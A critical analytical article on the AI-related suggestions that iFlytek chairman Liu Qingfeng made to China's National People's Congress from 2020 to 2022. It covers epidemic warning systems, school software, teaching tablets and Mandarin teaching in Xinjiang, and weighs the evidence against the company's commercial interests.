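# Liu Qingfeng's proposals to China's National People's Congress, 2020–2022: epidemic control, AI talent and digital public services

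## Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek and the three NPC sessions

Liu Qingfeng is the chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese company that makes speech recognition and other AI software. He is also a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature. The NPC meets once a year alongside the CPPCC, a national political advisory body, and the Chinese press calls the two meetings the Two Sessions. At the sessions of 2020, 2021 and 2022, Liu asked the state to use AI in epidemic control, schools, clinics and elderly care, and to give more support to AI research and training. He still held both positions in March 2026, when *AI将成为全民智能助手* (郑 and 杨, 2026), an article in the China Securities Journal, described his request that AI services become part of China's basic public health programme.

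### iFlytek's business and owners

iFlytek dates from 1999 and has its head office in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. It grew fast in the years of the three sessions. Revenue went from 10.1 billion yuan in 2019 to 13.0 billion in 2020 and 18.3 billion in 2021, a rise of more than four-fifths in two years, as 科大讯飞 (2022), which is iFlytek under its Chinese name, stated in the summary of its annual report. Profit attributable to shareholders rose from 0.82 billion to 1.56 billion yuan over the same period.

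The company's school business has three kinds of customers. City and district governments buy a package for all the schools in their area. Individual schools buy software that analyses pupils' results, and systems for spoken-English exams. Parents buy study tablets and personalised workbooks. By the company's count, more than 8,000 schools and nearly four million pupils used its graded homework service in 2021, and tablet sales to families grew by 150% that year.

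iFlytek's main health care product is a clinical assistant, software that reads a patient's record and suggests diagnoses to the doctor. It is meant for primary care, which in China means village clinics, township health centres and community health centres. The company reported that more than 50,000 doctors were using it across 284 counties and districts. iFlytek also supplies calling robots, which telephone many people, ask set questions in a synthetic voice and record the answers.

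Governments buy city management platforms from iFlytek, and more than 1,500 courts use its speech-to-text service. The NPC, where Liu was a deputy, has also used the company's transcription system to help produce bulletins of meetings at the Two Sessions.

China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, was iFlytek's largest shareholder at the end of 2021, with 10.66%, but it did not control the company. Liu held 7.24% himself and another 2.46% through a company he controls. He had signed an agreement to act in concert with the asset-management company of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), which owned 3.59%, and the filing lists the two of them as the controlling parties. In July 2021, between the second and third sessions, iFlytek issued new shares to Liu and his company, which raised his stake. He therefore had a large personal financial interest in the firm's growth.

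### What a suggestion is, and who must answer it

English-language reports usually call Liu's requests "proposals", a word that covers two different things. The 2015 version of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Deputies*, or Deputies Law, governed both throughout 2020–2022.

Under that law, deputies could introduce a bill (*yi'an*) only jointly. The bill had to fall within the NPC's powers and set out its subject, its grounds and a plan. The presidium, which runs the session, then decided whether to put the bill on the agenda, sometimes after consulting a special committee.

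A suggestion (*jianyi*) is a written request that a deputy can send alone, on any area of public work, at any time of year. Under the law, it was to be "clear and specific". Nobody votes on it, and it does not become law.

The ministry or other body that received a deputy's suggestion had to reply within three months, or six if the matter was wide-ranging or hard to handle, and had to consult the deputy while it worked on the reply. The 2015 text of the law did not specify who passes suggestions on. An amendment of March 2025 gave this task to the offices of the NPC's Standing Committee, as Wei shows in *Law on the Delegates to the National People's Congress* (2025), which sets the old and new texts side by side. Neither version requires the receiving body to agree with the deputy, so it can meet the deadline with a refusal.

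The same rules explain why most of what outsiders know about Liu's suggestions comes from newspapers. The law required the authorities to publish a report on how they had handled deputies' suggestions, but not the suggestions themselves or the individual replies. Some ministries post replies on their websites. In practice, a suggestion becomes public when the deputy or the deputy's company tells reporters about it. The resulting articles contain the parts that the deputy chose to stress and the journalist chose to print, and they sometimes mislabel the text. For example, the trade newspaper 中国贸易报 (2021) called one of Liu's texts a *yi'an*, although nothing in its article points to joint sponsors or a place on the agenda.

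### The suggestions by year

The record is best for 2022. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2022) reported that Liu made eight suggestions. *两会上的校友代表* (2022), a page on alumni at the Two Sessions in the USTC campus newspaper 中国科大报, described each of them. The newspaper's editors compiled the page from state television and four other outlets.

According to press reports, Liu made seven proposals in 2021. Xinhua's *China should build AI-enabled disease prevention, control system* (2021) and Zhou's *Deputy calls for AI-powered system to bolster epidemic prevention capabilities* (2021) both cover one for a national epidemic warning system. The trade newspaper covered another, on chips and basic software. The fullest account from 2020 is of a suggestion on schools. It appears in *中国教育经济与基础教育创新信息简报* (2020), a digest of that year's education proposals by 未来教育研究中心, a research centre at Beijing Normal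 University.

| Year | Subject of the suggestion | State bodies named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Wider use of AI in schools, to cut the workload of pupils and teachers and fit teaching to each pupil | Not known | 未来教育研究中心 |
| 2021 | A national AI system for preventing and controlling epidemics and major diseases | Not known | Xinhua; Zhou |
| 2021 | Joint development of AI with key industries such as chip design and basic software, for a supply chain under Chinese control | Not known | 中国贸易报 |
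| 2022 | Standards for AI teaching terminals (tablets and similar devices for lessons and homework) | Not known | 中国科大报; China Daily |
| 2022 | AI screening of all school pupils for depression, with treatment under public medical insurance | Education ministry, National Health Commission, national and local medical insurance bureaus | 中国科大报 |
| 2022 | AI teaching of the national language and of a shared Chinese national identity | Not known | 中国科大报 |
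| 2022 | AI in the management of chronic disease | Not known | 中国科大报 |
| 2022 | Mutual recognition of test results between hospitals | Not known | 中国科大报 |
| 2022 | AI and robots in the care of old people | Not known | 中国科大报; China Daily |
| 2022 | Translated video calls over 5G networks | Not known | 中国科大报 |
| 2022 | Lower costs of raising children, and shared upbringing by family, school and society | Not known | 中国科大报 |

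The table is complete only for 2022. It includes two of the seven suggestions from 2021 and one from 2020, a year for which even the total is uncertain. The column on state bodies is also thin, because newspapers reported what Liu wanted much more than which office would have to reply. The depression entry lists the bodies Liu wanted to act, which probably received the suggestion, though this isn't certain.

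Liu also spoke to reporters often in these years, though no one was obliged to reply to these remarks. In May 2020 he discussed using AI against the coronavirus, and China Daily's *NPC deputy shares how AI can help fight virus globally* (2020) put the number of follow-up telephone calls made with iFlytek's technology at more than 59 million. The same year he told People's Daily Online that AI could help to end poverty by evening out access to teachers and doctors and by creating jobs, such as those at the company's data-labelling sites in Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech leader says AI can play a role in Beijing's goal* reported these remarks along with the complaint that such work is repetitive and far from the skilled employment that AI's promoters had promised.

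The two forms are not always easy to tell apart. Zhou wrote that Liu called for an epidemic system "on the sidelines" of the 2021 session, so some of the wording in the press may come from interviews rather than the written text.

Liu's 2020–2022 suggestions are mostly about particular uses of AI in public services. In 2018 and 2019, he had called more broadly for a national AI strategy, with faster building of AI infrastructure, more innovation and more trained researchers. China Daily's *IFlytek chief urges AI innovation* (2019) reported on the 2019 proposals. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he turned to large language models and urged China to close what he called a significant gap, according to China Daily's *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models* (2023).

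### The company's interest

Many of these suggestions would have raised demand for products that iFlytek already sold or was about to sell. The clearest example is the 5G suggestion of March 2022, in which Liu asked for China to be first in the world with video calls that translate speech on an ordinary phone, without an app. That same month, during the Winter Paralympics in Beijing, iFlytek and China Mobile launched a 5G calling service that turned speech into text for deaf users. They had also designed its platform for calls between speakers of different languages. China Mobile was iFlytek's largest shareholder, so publicly promoting such calls would have benefited both companies.

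Other proposals were nearly as close to iFlytek's business. In 2020 Liu asked the government to let parents pay voluntarily for personalised teaching content, and iFlytek sold personalised workbooks to parents. His 2022 suggestion on language and national identity cited the company's teaching system, which was already in regular use at 266 schools and kindergartens in Pishan, a county in Xinjiang. His 2021 request for home-grown chips and software was also relevant to the company, because in 2019 the United States had put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms. The link is much weaker for the mutual recognition of hospital tests. In the suggestion on the costs of raising children, Liu sought better conditions for working mothers, and it is hard to see what iFlytek would have sold as a result.

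In February 2020 iFlytek told the financial site 01Caijing (零壹財經) that the epidemic had brought it business opportunities (*科大訊飛:未來幾年,是人工智能整個格局定義的窗口期*, 2020). The company thought that an AI firm moves ahead of the rest by being the first to meet a pressing need with good technology and then continuing to receive data from its users. It said that growth in current profit was not its first goal. On that reasoning, a contract with a school district or a health bureau is worth more than its price because it brings in users early.

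The Deputies Law covered such conflicts only narrowly. Deputies keep their ordinary jobs, and the law required them to manage the relationship between job and office properly. It also barred them from using the office for personal gain in "economic activities such as bidding". A general request for standards or public spending seems to fall outside that wording. The law did not require deputies to declare a business interest in a suggestion they made. The 2025 amendment went somewhat further and banned deputies from doing business in disguised form through their office.

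In Liu's defence, a legislature of part-time deputies expects a hospital director to talk about hospitals and the head of an AI company to talk about AI, and Liu made no secret of where he worked. His commercial interest does not make his claims false, but iFlytek's figures about its own products need independent support before readers give them much weight.

### Three kinds of evidence

Liu seldom asked for something without offering grounds, and the grounds fall into three groups.

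Reports from systems in use give counts and results for products, such as the 59 million follow-up calls. They usually come from the company or from the office that bought the product. A large count is good evidence that a system can run at scale, but it is weak evidence of benefit, which also depends on how many of the calls found a sick person and what health workers would have done without them.

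Official statistics and pilots are government figures on a shortage or gap and the experience of places with officially approved trials. For example, Bengbu, a city in Anhui, adopted iFlytek's school package citywide, and the education ministry then chose the city for three trial and demonstration programmes between August 2020 and September 2021. The ministry's choice is a sign of official confidence, but results from similar cities without the software would be needed to tell whether it helped Bengbu's pupils do better.

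In 2022 Liu cited the shortage of care workers for old people as a reason to bring care robots into use sooner. Surveys and evidence of social need can show how many people have a problem or want help with it, but not whether a particular remedy is a good one. Even if the shortage is serious, the argument also needs evidence that robots would be a good way to address it.

Liu often gave several grounds for a single suggestion. He relied mostly on systems in use when arguing about epidemics, on statistics and pilots for talent and schools, and on surveys and social need for health and old age.

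## Epidemic control: the case from systems already in use

When Liu asked in March 2021 for a national AI system to fight epidemics, he could cite a year of use by health offices in much of China. Since the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak, they had used iFlytek's software to telephone residents and search patient records. Liu told Xinhua that AI had performed beyond expectations and played a vital role in tracking infections and training primary-care doctors.

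### Calling robots in early 2020

By mid-February 2020, health commissions and primary-care doctors in 18 provincial-level areas were using the calling robots, iFlytek told 01Caijing. The areas included Hubei, where the outbreak began. In a script printed in China Daily's *AI enterprises show strength in anti-virus fight* (2020), the robot said it was calling from the epidemic prevention headquarters. It asked whether the person was in Wuhan, how many people were in the family and whether the person had a temperature above 37.3°C.

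Such calls follow a branching list of questions. The Beijing city government's list for machine-led screening, which is not specific to iFlytek, starts with symptoms. People who report a fever get questions about how high it went and whether medicine brought it down, and people with a cough get one about phlegm. The next questions cover how long the symptoms have lasted and whether, in the past 14 days, the person has been to Wuhan or met anyone from an affected area. Staff can then concentrate on the people whose answers are worrying. *Example Applications of Digital Health Technology for Epidemic Prevention and Control* (2020), a collection by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, describes another company's robot that worked this way in Langfang, a city near Beijing. The robot served nearly 40,000 people, and those it flagged got a second follow-up.

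All the large totals for iFlytek's robots come from iFlytek, and they are hard to reconcile. According to *iFlytek banking on AI to fight against epidemic* (Cheng, 2020), the company said in mid-February that its robots had reached 6.99 million people since the start of the month, calling an average of 800,000 a day. In April, *China-designed survey calls fortify South Korea* (Ma, 2020) gave a total of 7.67 million people for 21 January to 4 February, again with 800,000 a day. But 7.67 million people over those 15 days is about 510,000 a day, and the February total works out to just over 400,000 a day. Perhaps the 800,000 refers to the busiest days, or to calls rather than people.

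The 59 million follow-up calls that Liu cited in May also don't show how many people were called. In Beixinjing, a subdistrict of Shanghai, the system called residents in home quarantine twice a day, so one person would receive 28 calls over 14 days. It also told residents how to buy masks, which is useful but doesn't detect infections. China Daily gave the 59 million as a total "up to now", so it may include calls from before the epidemic.

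iFlytek's claims about efficiency vary even more. The company told the China Daily reporters that its robots made screening more than five times as efficient, and it told 01Caijing that in Beixinjing they were hundreds of times as efficient as calls by hand. The larger figure may compare only the dialling, since software can make many calls at once, while the smaller one may include the staff time that remains. Neither report gives a baseline.

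None of the published totals includes the figures needed to show a benefit, such as how many people answered the calls, how many of them the robot flagged and how many of those tested positive. The robots also rely on people's answers, so they miss infected people who have no symptoms and know of no exposure. South Korea's adoption of the system on 24 March, through iFlytek's partner Hancom, adds little evidence of a benefit because iFlytek had offered its part of the technology free of charge.

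In one iFlytek case in the CAICT collection, the benefit is easier to believe. Doctors in a temporary hospital in Wuhan wore two layers of gloves, which made typing very difficult, so they dictated their records and iFlytek's software transcribed them. Even for this case, the collection is not really independent evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that analysed it, noted that CAICT had compiled it from state media, company press releases and similar sources.

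### The clinical assistant and its exam

iFlytek developed its clinical assistant with Tsinghua University. In March 2018 the assistant began a trial at a community health centre in Hefei, where it wrote up consultations and suggested prescriptions from similar cases, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-general practitioner system starts hospital trial* (2018). In the epidemic it took on another job. The company told 01Caijing that the assistant could search records for likely patients and speed up reports from primary care to higher levels, and that it had already produced real results. It did not give the number of cases found.

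Liu's favourite evidence for the assistant's competence was its result in the written test of China's national medical licensing examination. In 2017 iFlytek's system scored 456 points, 96 above the pass mark. *Cognitive Computing-Based CDSS in Medical Practice*, a review of software that supports doctors' decisions, reported that the system outscored 96.3% of human examinees and called the result strong proof of near-human performance. In May 2020 Liu went further, saying the pass meant the system could act as a general practitioner in daily work.

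Passing a written exam does not show that the system will work for village doctors. Exam questions include the relevant facts, while a village doctor has to get them by asking, listening and examining, often from a patient who leaves things out. The exam is even weaker evidence for epidemic control, because nobody could have tested the system in 2017 on a disease that appeared at the end of 2019, and an early-warning system is most valuable for diseases that are not yet in the textbooks.

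An official of Anhui's health commission told 杨, a reporter for the newspaper 健康报, that the assistant had reached 1,702 township and community health centres and 17,000 village clinics since 2018, and that 32,000 doctors were using it. In one case the article describes, the software listed three possible diagnoses for a villager, the doctor confirmed the third (acute purulent tonsillitis), and the software then warned of the patient's penicillin allergy. Such a warning could prevent serious harm, but a newspaper is unlikely to hear about cases in which the list was wrong.

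iFlytek (2025) offered something closer to a result for the region of Ningxia: over 320 million diagnostic suggestions and more than 110,000 corrected errors. That is about one correction for every 2,900 suggestions. It could still be worth having, if someone other than the company had decided what counted as an error and how many new errors the software caused.

The most detailed independent study of such tools in Chinese primary care concerns a different product. *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined a diagnostic assistant called Brilliant Doctor in Pinggu, a rural district of Beijing, about six months after its introduction there. The researchers, who had no ties to the developer, approached all 18 local clinics, and six agreed to take part. They observed doctors at work over ten days and interviewed 22 clinicians. The software fitted poorly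 with the clinics' workflow, had technical and usability problems, and showed too little of its reasoning for doctors to trust it easily. All 22 clinicians were nevertheless positive about the future of such assistants. The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy, and the six clinics may differ from the twelve that did not take part, but it does show that installing an assistant does not ensure that doctors will rely on it.

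### What Liu proposed in 2021

The suggestion of March 2021 joined these products into one national system against infectious and other major diseases. Zhou and Xinhua described its parts rather than a full procedure, but the parts fit together roughly as follows:

1. Software scans the records that doctors write and looks for signs of an infectious disease.
2. It flags a suspected case.
3. A calling robot telephones the patient and asks about symptoms, travel and contacts.
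4. A doctor or investigator examines the record and the answers, and confirms or drops the suspicion. Liu called this division of work "human-machine coupling".
5. The disease-control authority receives an alert and decides what to do.

The robots would also follow up confirmed patients. Liu wanted the alerts to use a multi-point trigger, in which any of several sources can raise an alarm. *公共卫生应急精准防控与一体化管理* (刘, 张 and colleagues, 2021), a paper on precise epidemic control, contrasts this with the "single-point" warning that comes from medical institutions alone. It lists further sources, including customs, transport, markets, agriculture, weather services and schools. Pharmacy sales and emergency calls can also help.

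Liu argued that such a system could find signs of contagion before an outbreak and that primary care had too few staff. He also asked for more support for research on the key technologies. In *突发公共卫生事件智慧应急发展探讨*, a study of emergency response, 姚, 金 and colleagues (2021) found similar weaknesses. China's warning system still ran on technology from 2008, relied mainly on confirmed diagnoses from medical institutions, and lacked data on symptoms, contacts and travel. Disease-control centres were also short of staff.

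According to the same study, the average time to report infectious diseases and health emergencies had fallen from five days to four hours. Any time AI might save would therefore come mostly before the report, while patients with similar symptoms visit different clinics and nobody has connected the cases. A new disease also has no official category to report it under. The delay before reporting is a better argument for scanning records than the call counts are.

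Much of the design was already official policy, at least locally. Shanghai's public health plan for 2020–2022, dated June 2020, included a multi-point warning system. 刘 and colleagues also named Hubei, Shanxi, Hunan, Henan, Hebei and Chongqing as having begun to build such mechanisms during the epidemic. Chinese epidemiologists had argued for a national multi-point mechanism in a November 2020 journal article. Liu's contribution was therefore mainly the request to run the trigger nationally with AI that reads records and makes calls, rather than the trigger itself. iFlytek had told 01Caijing in February 2020 that its products already performed those two functions, and had predicted that every part of the health system would need them.

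### Why most alarms would be false

A system that reads every record can raise more false alarms than true ones at the start of an outbreak, because true cases are rare then. The following example is illustrative and does not describe iFlytek's software.

Suppose clinics record 1,000,000 visits and 100 of the patients have the disease. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90% of true cases, or 90 of the 100. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 visits, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.99%.

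Checking those flags would take doctors about 840 hours at five minutes each, and Liu's starting point was that primary care had too few staff. Calling robots could reduce the load by asking the first questions. But doctors who see a hundred false alarms for each true one may stop checking them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of a decision-support system's alerts.

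A second signal can help or hurt, depending on how the designers combine it with the first. In the table, the second signal has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, and their errors are assumed to be independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Either of two signals | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
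| Both signals together | 81 | 100 | 45% |

A simple multi-point trigger follows the middle rule. It misses almost nothing, which is the purpose of an early warning, but it doubles the false alarms. A doctor's check is closer to the last rule, which removes nearly all the false alarms but misses nine more cases. This gain assumes that the doctor's errors are independent of the software's. A doctor who only rereads the record will tend to repeat the software's mistakes, whereas an examination or a laboratory test adds new information. Health authorities can also look for clusters, since twenty flags in one town in one week matter more than false alarms spread over a whole province.

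姚 and colleagues saw the same trade-off. They recommended that authorities keep evaluating a system while it runs and adjusting its balance between sensitivity and specificity. Liu's reported remarks contain no figures for sensitivity or specificity.

### Results from later systems

*Construction and effectiveness evaluation of a knowledge-based infectious disease monitoring* describes a system, not identified as iFlytek's, that covered a large Chinese general hospital and its three branches from December 2021 to November 2022. It analysed 4,497,091 records and produced 12,027 alerts. Doctors reported 54.6% of these as infectious disease, accepted another 43.8% as valid without reporting them, and rejected the remaining 1.6%.

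This is because 87% of the reported alerts concerned COVID-19 in patients who had tested positive. An alert based on a positive test will seldom be wrong, but it comes after somebody has already suspected the disease and ordered the test. The system therefore helped doctors report known infections, which is useful, but this is little evidence that it can find unknown ones. We also cannot tell from the alert counts how many cases the system missed.

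Reminders of this kind seem to improve reporting. *闭环管理机制驱动的智慧化传染病监控系统的实践与应用* reports that the share of cases that went unreported at a Guangzhou hospital fell from 12.82% to 8.78% after the hospital introduced a monitoring system in November 2022. The study compared results before and after the change at only one hospital, and China abandoned its strict COVID-19 controls during the same period, so the software may not account for all of the improvement.

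For outbreaks of known diseases, AI also has to outperform an older system that sometimes worked very well. *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China* describes China's automated alert system, which has applied statistical algorithms to reports of notifiable diseases since April 2008. In a study summarised by *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*, the system detected every dengue outbreak, with a specificity of 99.8% and a median time to detection of three days. Its weakness, as already described, is that it needs a diagnosis first.

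The system closest to Liu's suggestion now runs in Hefei, iFlytek's home city. *传染病预警多点触发系统的设计与实现* (陈, 胡 and colleagues, 2024) describes a multi-point system that takes data from 1,425 primary-care institutions, 18 hospitals, more than 2,580 schools, 4,134 pharmacies and four laboratories. It covers 55 infectious diseases and six groups of symptoms. It had prompted doctors to file a report 121,000 times and had led to more than 54,000 new case reports. One of the paper's four authors works for iFlytek and the other three work for the city's health information centre, so the account comes from the system's builders. It is still much better evidence than a call count, because a new case report is a real step towards control. The paper does not show whether Hefei noticed any outbreak earlier than it would have without the system.

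Other places have taken similar steps. Anhui's provincial government has ordered monitoring and early-warning centres at province, city and county level. In *Automatic Warning Practice of Multi-Source Surveillance and Multi-Point Trigger for Infectious Diseases*, Lu, Fu and colleagues studied an automatic warning system in a district of Hangzhou in early 2024. Liu had identified a real problem, but five years of building these systems have not solved it. In a strategic study for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 王, 陈 and colleagues found that China still discovered new threats too late, that its warnings were not accurate enough and that its data remained poorly integrated. In *An Open-Source Data Driven Hybrid Modeling System for Infectious Disease Surveillance*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote in 2026 that existing surveillance was fragmented and relied on laboratory confirmation, even though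 China by then had a multi-point framework.

### Patient data

Liu Yan, another deputy at the same session and a deputy head of Shanghai's Minhang district, raised the main objection. He told Zhou that the country had to protect data better if it was going to keep using such technology in routine epidemic control, and pointed to several incidents in which data on COVID-19 patients, suspected cases and their close contacts had leaked online. Zhou's article includes no reply from Liu Qingfeng, who does not mention safeguards in his remarks there or to Xinhua.

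The objection is stronger against a permanent warning system than against the emergency calls of 2020. The software has to read everyone's records to find the few people with a new disease, and a multi-point design adds data on school absences and medicine purchases. According to the 2024 paper *Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Public Healthcare*, the Hefei system had created 14.4 million disease files in a city that had a little over eight million people in 2018. A leak from such a system could expose far more than a list of COVID-19 contacts.

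Disease-control offices can avoid some of the risk by looking for clusters in data without names and having a doctor identify the patient only when an alert needs checking. 姚 and colleagues recommended encryption and asked lawmakers to address privacy and data security when they revised the emergency laws. They also accepted that the authorities might use intrusive methods under temporary rules in a major emergency. That leaves open who decides when the emergency is over and what then happens to the data.

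## Talent, research and schools: the case from statistics and pilots

Liu's plans for epidemic control needed researchers to build the systems and doctors who knew when to overrule them. His case for having AI do part of the teaching in schools relied more on official figures and on places that had already tried it.

### Research and training

In March 2021, Liu asked for more research support because, he told Xinhua, AI can automatically detect the risk of major infectious diseases. He also wanted China to train specialists in medical AI and to teach primary-care doctors enough about AI to work with it. Training the doctors is probably the most useful of these proposals, but assistants like the one Wang and colleagues studied don't display their reasoning, and training can't supply it.

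Little else is known about what Liu asked for on university training and basic research at these three sessions, though he had been more specific before. Yicai Global's *China Should Teach Basic AI Courses in Grade School, iFLYTEK Chairman Urges*, apparently from 2018, reported that he wanted basic AI courses from elementary school onwards, core AI courses in vocational colleges and universities, and better preparation for teachers. The education ministry had by then added some AI to the senior high school curriculum.

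### The 2020 suggestion on schools

In 2020 Liu asked the government to spread AI through its demonstration zones for smart education, which it had chosen to try out digital teaching. According to the digest by 未来教育研究中心, the zones would use AI to reduce the workload of pupils and teachers and to tailor lessons to each pupil. Inspectors would use these two results as core criteria in judging each zone. The government would hold national meetings at zones with good results so that other places could copy them quickly.

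This is one of Liu's better ideas because it ties official approval to a result. A city that bought thousands of tablets without reducing homework would fail. But the wording weakens the idea, because the criterion was a lighter load *brought about by technology*. A district that just set less homework would have had little to show the inspectors, even if its pupils got more sleep.

Others at the same Two Sessions thought the load had different causes. Zhu Yongxin, a CPPCC member, blamed teachers' overwork mainly on unlimited responsibility for pupils' safety, government departments that pushed their own campaigns into the classroom, and constant inspections. He wanted fewer inspections and a law on schools. A group of 108 CPPCC members sought to relieve pupils by judging them on more than exam results and giving more weight to physical education. Software that marks homework doesn't address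 inspections or entrance exams, and if Zhu was right, further inspections to confirm that AI had reduced teachers' work might add to it.

The criteria also needed to compare each zone with similar districts that did not use the software. In July 2021 the government introduced its double reduction policy to cut homework and tutoring everywhere, so homework could fall even without AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that daily homework fell from 120 minutes to 80 in a zone after AI arrived, and from 120 to 90 in similar districts without it. At most 10 minutes of the zone's 40-minute fall could be attributed to the software, but comparing only the zone's own figures before and after would attribute all 40 to it.

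Liu wanted the money to come from two sources. The first was "new infrastructure", the state-backed investment in digital systems that China was promoting in 2020. He asked for a special project under that heading for lighter workloads, individual teaching and a more even spread of education. The second was parents, who would be free to pay for personalised content and services on top of a basic education for all. Paid content conflicts with the aim of spreading education more evenly, and with Liu's promotion of AI that year as a way to even out access to teachers, because it goes to the children whose parents can afford it. If a teacher builds lessons around a platform, families may also feel they have little choice about paying.

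Using infrastructure money for education had wide support. Yang Yuanqing, the head of the computer maker Lenovo, wanted education to be a priority of new infrastructure. CPPCC members made two separate proposals to fund a national education network in the same way. In July 2021 the education ministry and five other bodies issued guidance on new infrastructure for education, with a target date of 2025. It covered networks, online platforms, digital materials, smart campuses, new applications and security. Because so many people had asked for similar measures, the guidance can't be attributed to Liu.

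iFlytek was nevertheless well placed to gain from it. A stockbroker's note, *六部委发布教育新基建指导意见，智慧教育再迎政策催化* (2021), matched the guidance to products that the company already sold, such as regional data centres and cloud platforms for education offices, and recommended the shares. Demonstrations had commercial value too. Another broker's note, *强者恒强，讯飞腾飞* (2021), put iFlytek's orders from Bengbu, Qingdao and the Jinshui district of Zhengzhou at 3.1 billion yuan together and expected them to serve as a long-term demonstration for other buyers. Education revenue grew by 71% in 2020 and made up almost a third of the company's total.

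### Does the software help pupils learn?

Software that records each pupil's mistakes and picks exercises to match could plausibly help pupils learn as much from fewer exercises, if the exercises are well chosen. When a teacher sets a class of forty the same exercises, some pupils waste time on material they have already mastered, while others are too far behind to follow.

An experiment with more than 4,000 schoolchildren in rural China gives a reason for caution. Earlier trials had found large benefits from computer-assisted learning, but those programmes usually gave children extra study time and adult help as well as a computer. *Isolating the "Tech" from EdTech* (Ma, Fairlie and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared computer sessions with pencil-and-paper sessions. The computer programme as a whole had positive effects, but the technology itself added little or nothing beyond the paper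 version.

iFlytek's product was not the one in this experiment, and software that adapts better to each child might do better. The experiment also measured learning rather than workload. But it shows what a pilot has to rule out before anyone credits the AI. If a demonstration zone gets new devices, teacher training and the attention of officials all at once, its results may improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the software.

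iFLYTEK's longest-running example is Tongxin Primary School in Jinzhai, a county in Anhui. The company's *AI-Empowered Rural Education* (2026) describes its work there since 2018, which combined AI, hardware and digital materials. The school moved from chalkboard lessons towards digital and more personalised ones. Eight years of use is a good sign that teachers can work with the system, which is more than many school technology projects achieve. It does not show how the pupils would have done with some other kind of help over the same period, such as two more teachers.

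### Standards and money for teaching terminals

By 2022 Liu had turned to devices, proposing a standard for AI teaching terminals such as tablets. According to Zhang's *IFLYTEK Chairman Proposes to Optimize Educational and Medical Services with AI Technology* (2022), the education ministry would draw up the standard with leading companies, and public finance authorities, schools and households would all set aside money for the devices. Liu presented this as a way to carry out the double reduction policy.

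Three years later, People's Daily (2025) described an English lesson at a Beijing middle school that used such equipment. Pupils speak into an iFlytek device on their desks. The software scores them by the rules of the local oral exam, marks the words they mispronounced and produces a report for each pupil. The teacher then has a general language model turn the words the class most often got wrong into a gap-filling exercise, which she can print within seconds. A teacher with more than thirty pupils can't listen to them all at once, so the device gives them practice they would otherwise not get. The Beijing teacher thought the equipment made pupils more interested and more focused.

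That gain is believable, but it doesn't clearly lighten the pupils' load, because much of the time saved is the teacher's and the pupils got an additional exercise.

Liu justified the standard by pointing to technical progress. According to 中国科大报, China's AI sector had made more than 30 breakthroughs in key technologies, and these could support a new kind of terminal. This is a reason to think the devices are possible, but it does not establish whether children need them, or at what age.

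There is still a good case for a standard. Without one, a school's exercises and records may not work on another company's tablets, so the school has to keep buying from the same company. A standard can also limit what data a device collects, or how long a young child looks at it. Limiting screen time had political weight because in 2020 one of China's minor parties had proposed including the rate of short-sightedness in the official assessment of schools. But large companies that work with the ministry on a standard can steer it towards features their own products already have, and smaller rivals then have to catch up.

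The request for household money is harder to defend. Double reduction was partly meant to relieve parents of the cost of private tutoring. If families spend the savings on study tablets, their total spending hasn't fallen. iFlytek's tablet sales to parents were already booming before Liu asked households to contribute. The company reported in a press release that its study tablet grew 200% in 2021, a higher figure than the one in its annual report.

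### Mandarin and the schools of Pishan

In 2021 Liu suggested using AI to teach Mandarin. He cited official statistics that 80.72% of people nationwide could speak it, but only 61.56% could in poorer areas.

The gap of 19 percentage points matters because someone who speaks no Mandarin has trouble finding work outside the home region or talking to a doctor from elsewhere. But the figures do not show who the non-speakers are or why they lack the language. If most of them are adults who left school long ago, AI in classrooms will do little to narrow the gap, and evening classes would do more. One possible reason for the gap is a shortage of good teachers, which AI might help with. Another is that many people in these areas grow up with a different language and have little daily use for Mandarin.

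iFlytek's staff gave the first reason. They told Xinmin Weekly (2022) that children in border regions learned Mandarin badly because their teachers' own command of it was limited. The company therefore built a learning platform that gave teachers and pupils a standard model of the language. This is a sensible use of speech technology. A machine can play a correct sentence as often as a child likes and score the child's attempt.

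In 2022 Liu gave language teaching a wider purpose, suggesting that AI be used to strengthen a shared Chinese national identity, which the Communist Party calls the "community of the Chinese nation". His example was Pishan, a county in southern Xinjiang where most people are Uyghur. In 2020, with support from the Anhui office that runs the province's aid to Xinjiang, iFlytek built a teaching system there with two parts, one for Mandarin and one for materials about the shared identity. Liu said the system had a remarkable effect in the county's 266 participating schools and kindergartens.

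The number of schools using the system doesn't justify that word, because it doesn't show how many hours children spent on the system or how well they spoke Mandarin afterwards. Wide use is unsurprising in a county where the authorities sponsor the project. Even a large improvement would be hard to attribute to the software, because Xinjiang's schools had been moving to Mandarin as the language of instruction since about 2017, and children taught in Mandarin all day will learn it with or without AI. A fair test would compare Pishan's pupils with those in a similar county that changed its language of instruction in the same way but didn't use the software. It would also measure how the pupils did in their other subjects and in Uyghur.

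The identity half of the project is even harder to evaluate. A test can measure pronunciation, but it cannot easily measure a child's sense of belonging to a nation, particularly when the child has good reason to give the expected answer.

### Criticism over Xinjiang and the Entity List

Many critics would object to the Pishan project even if it worked perfectly. In 2017 Hotan prefecture, which includes Pishan, ordered its schools to stop using Uyghur, according to Radio Free Asia. In 2023 a group of UN human rights experts warned that state boarding schools in Xinjiang taught almost entirely in Mandarin and separated Uyghur children from their families, and that this amounted to forced assimilation. On this view, using AI to teach Mandarin in Pishan makes a coercive policy more efficient. The Chinese government rejects the charge, saying that it protects minority languages and that Mandarin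 gives people in Xinjiang access to education and jobs.

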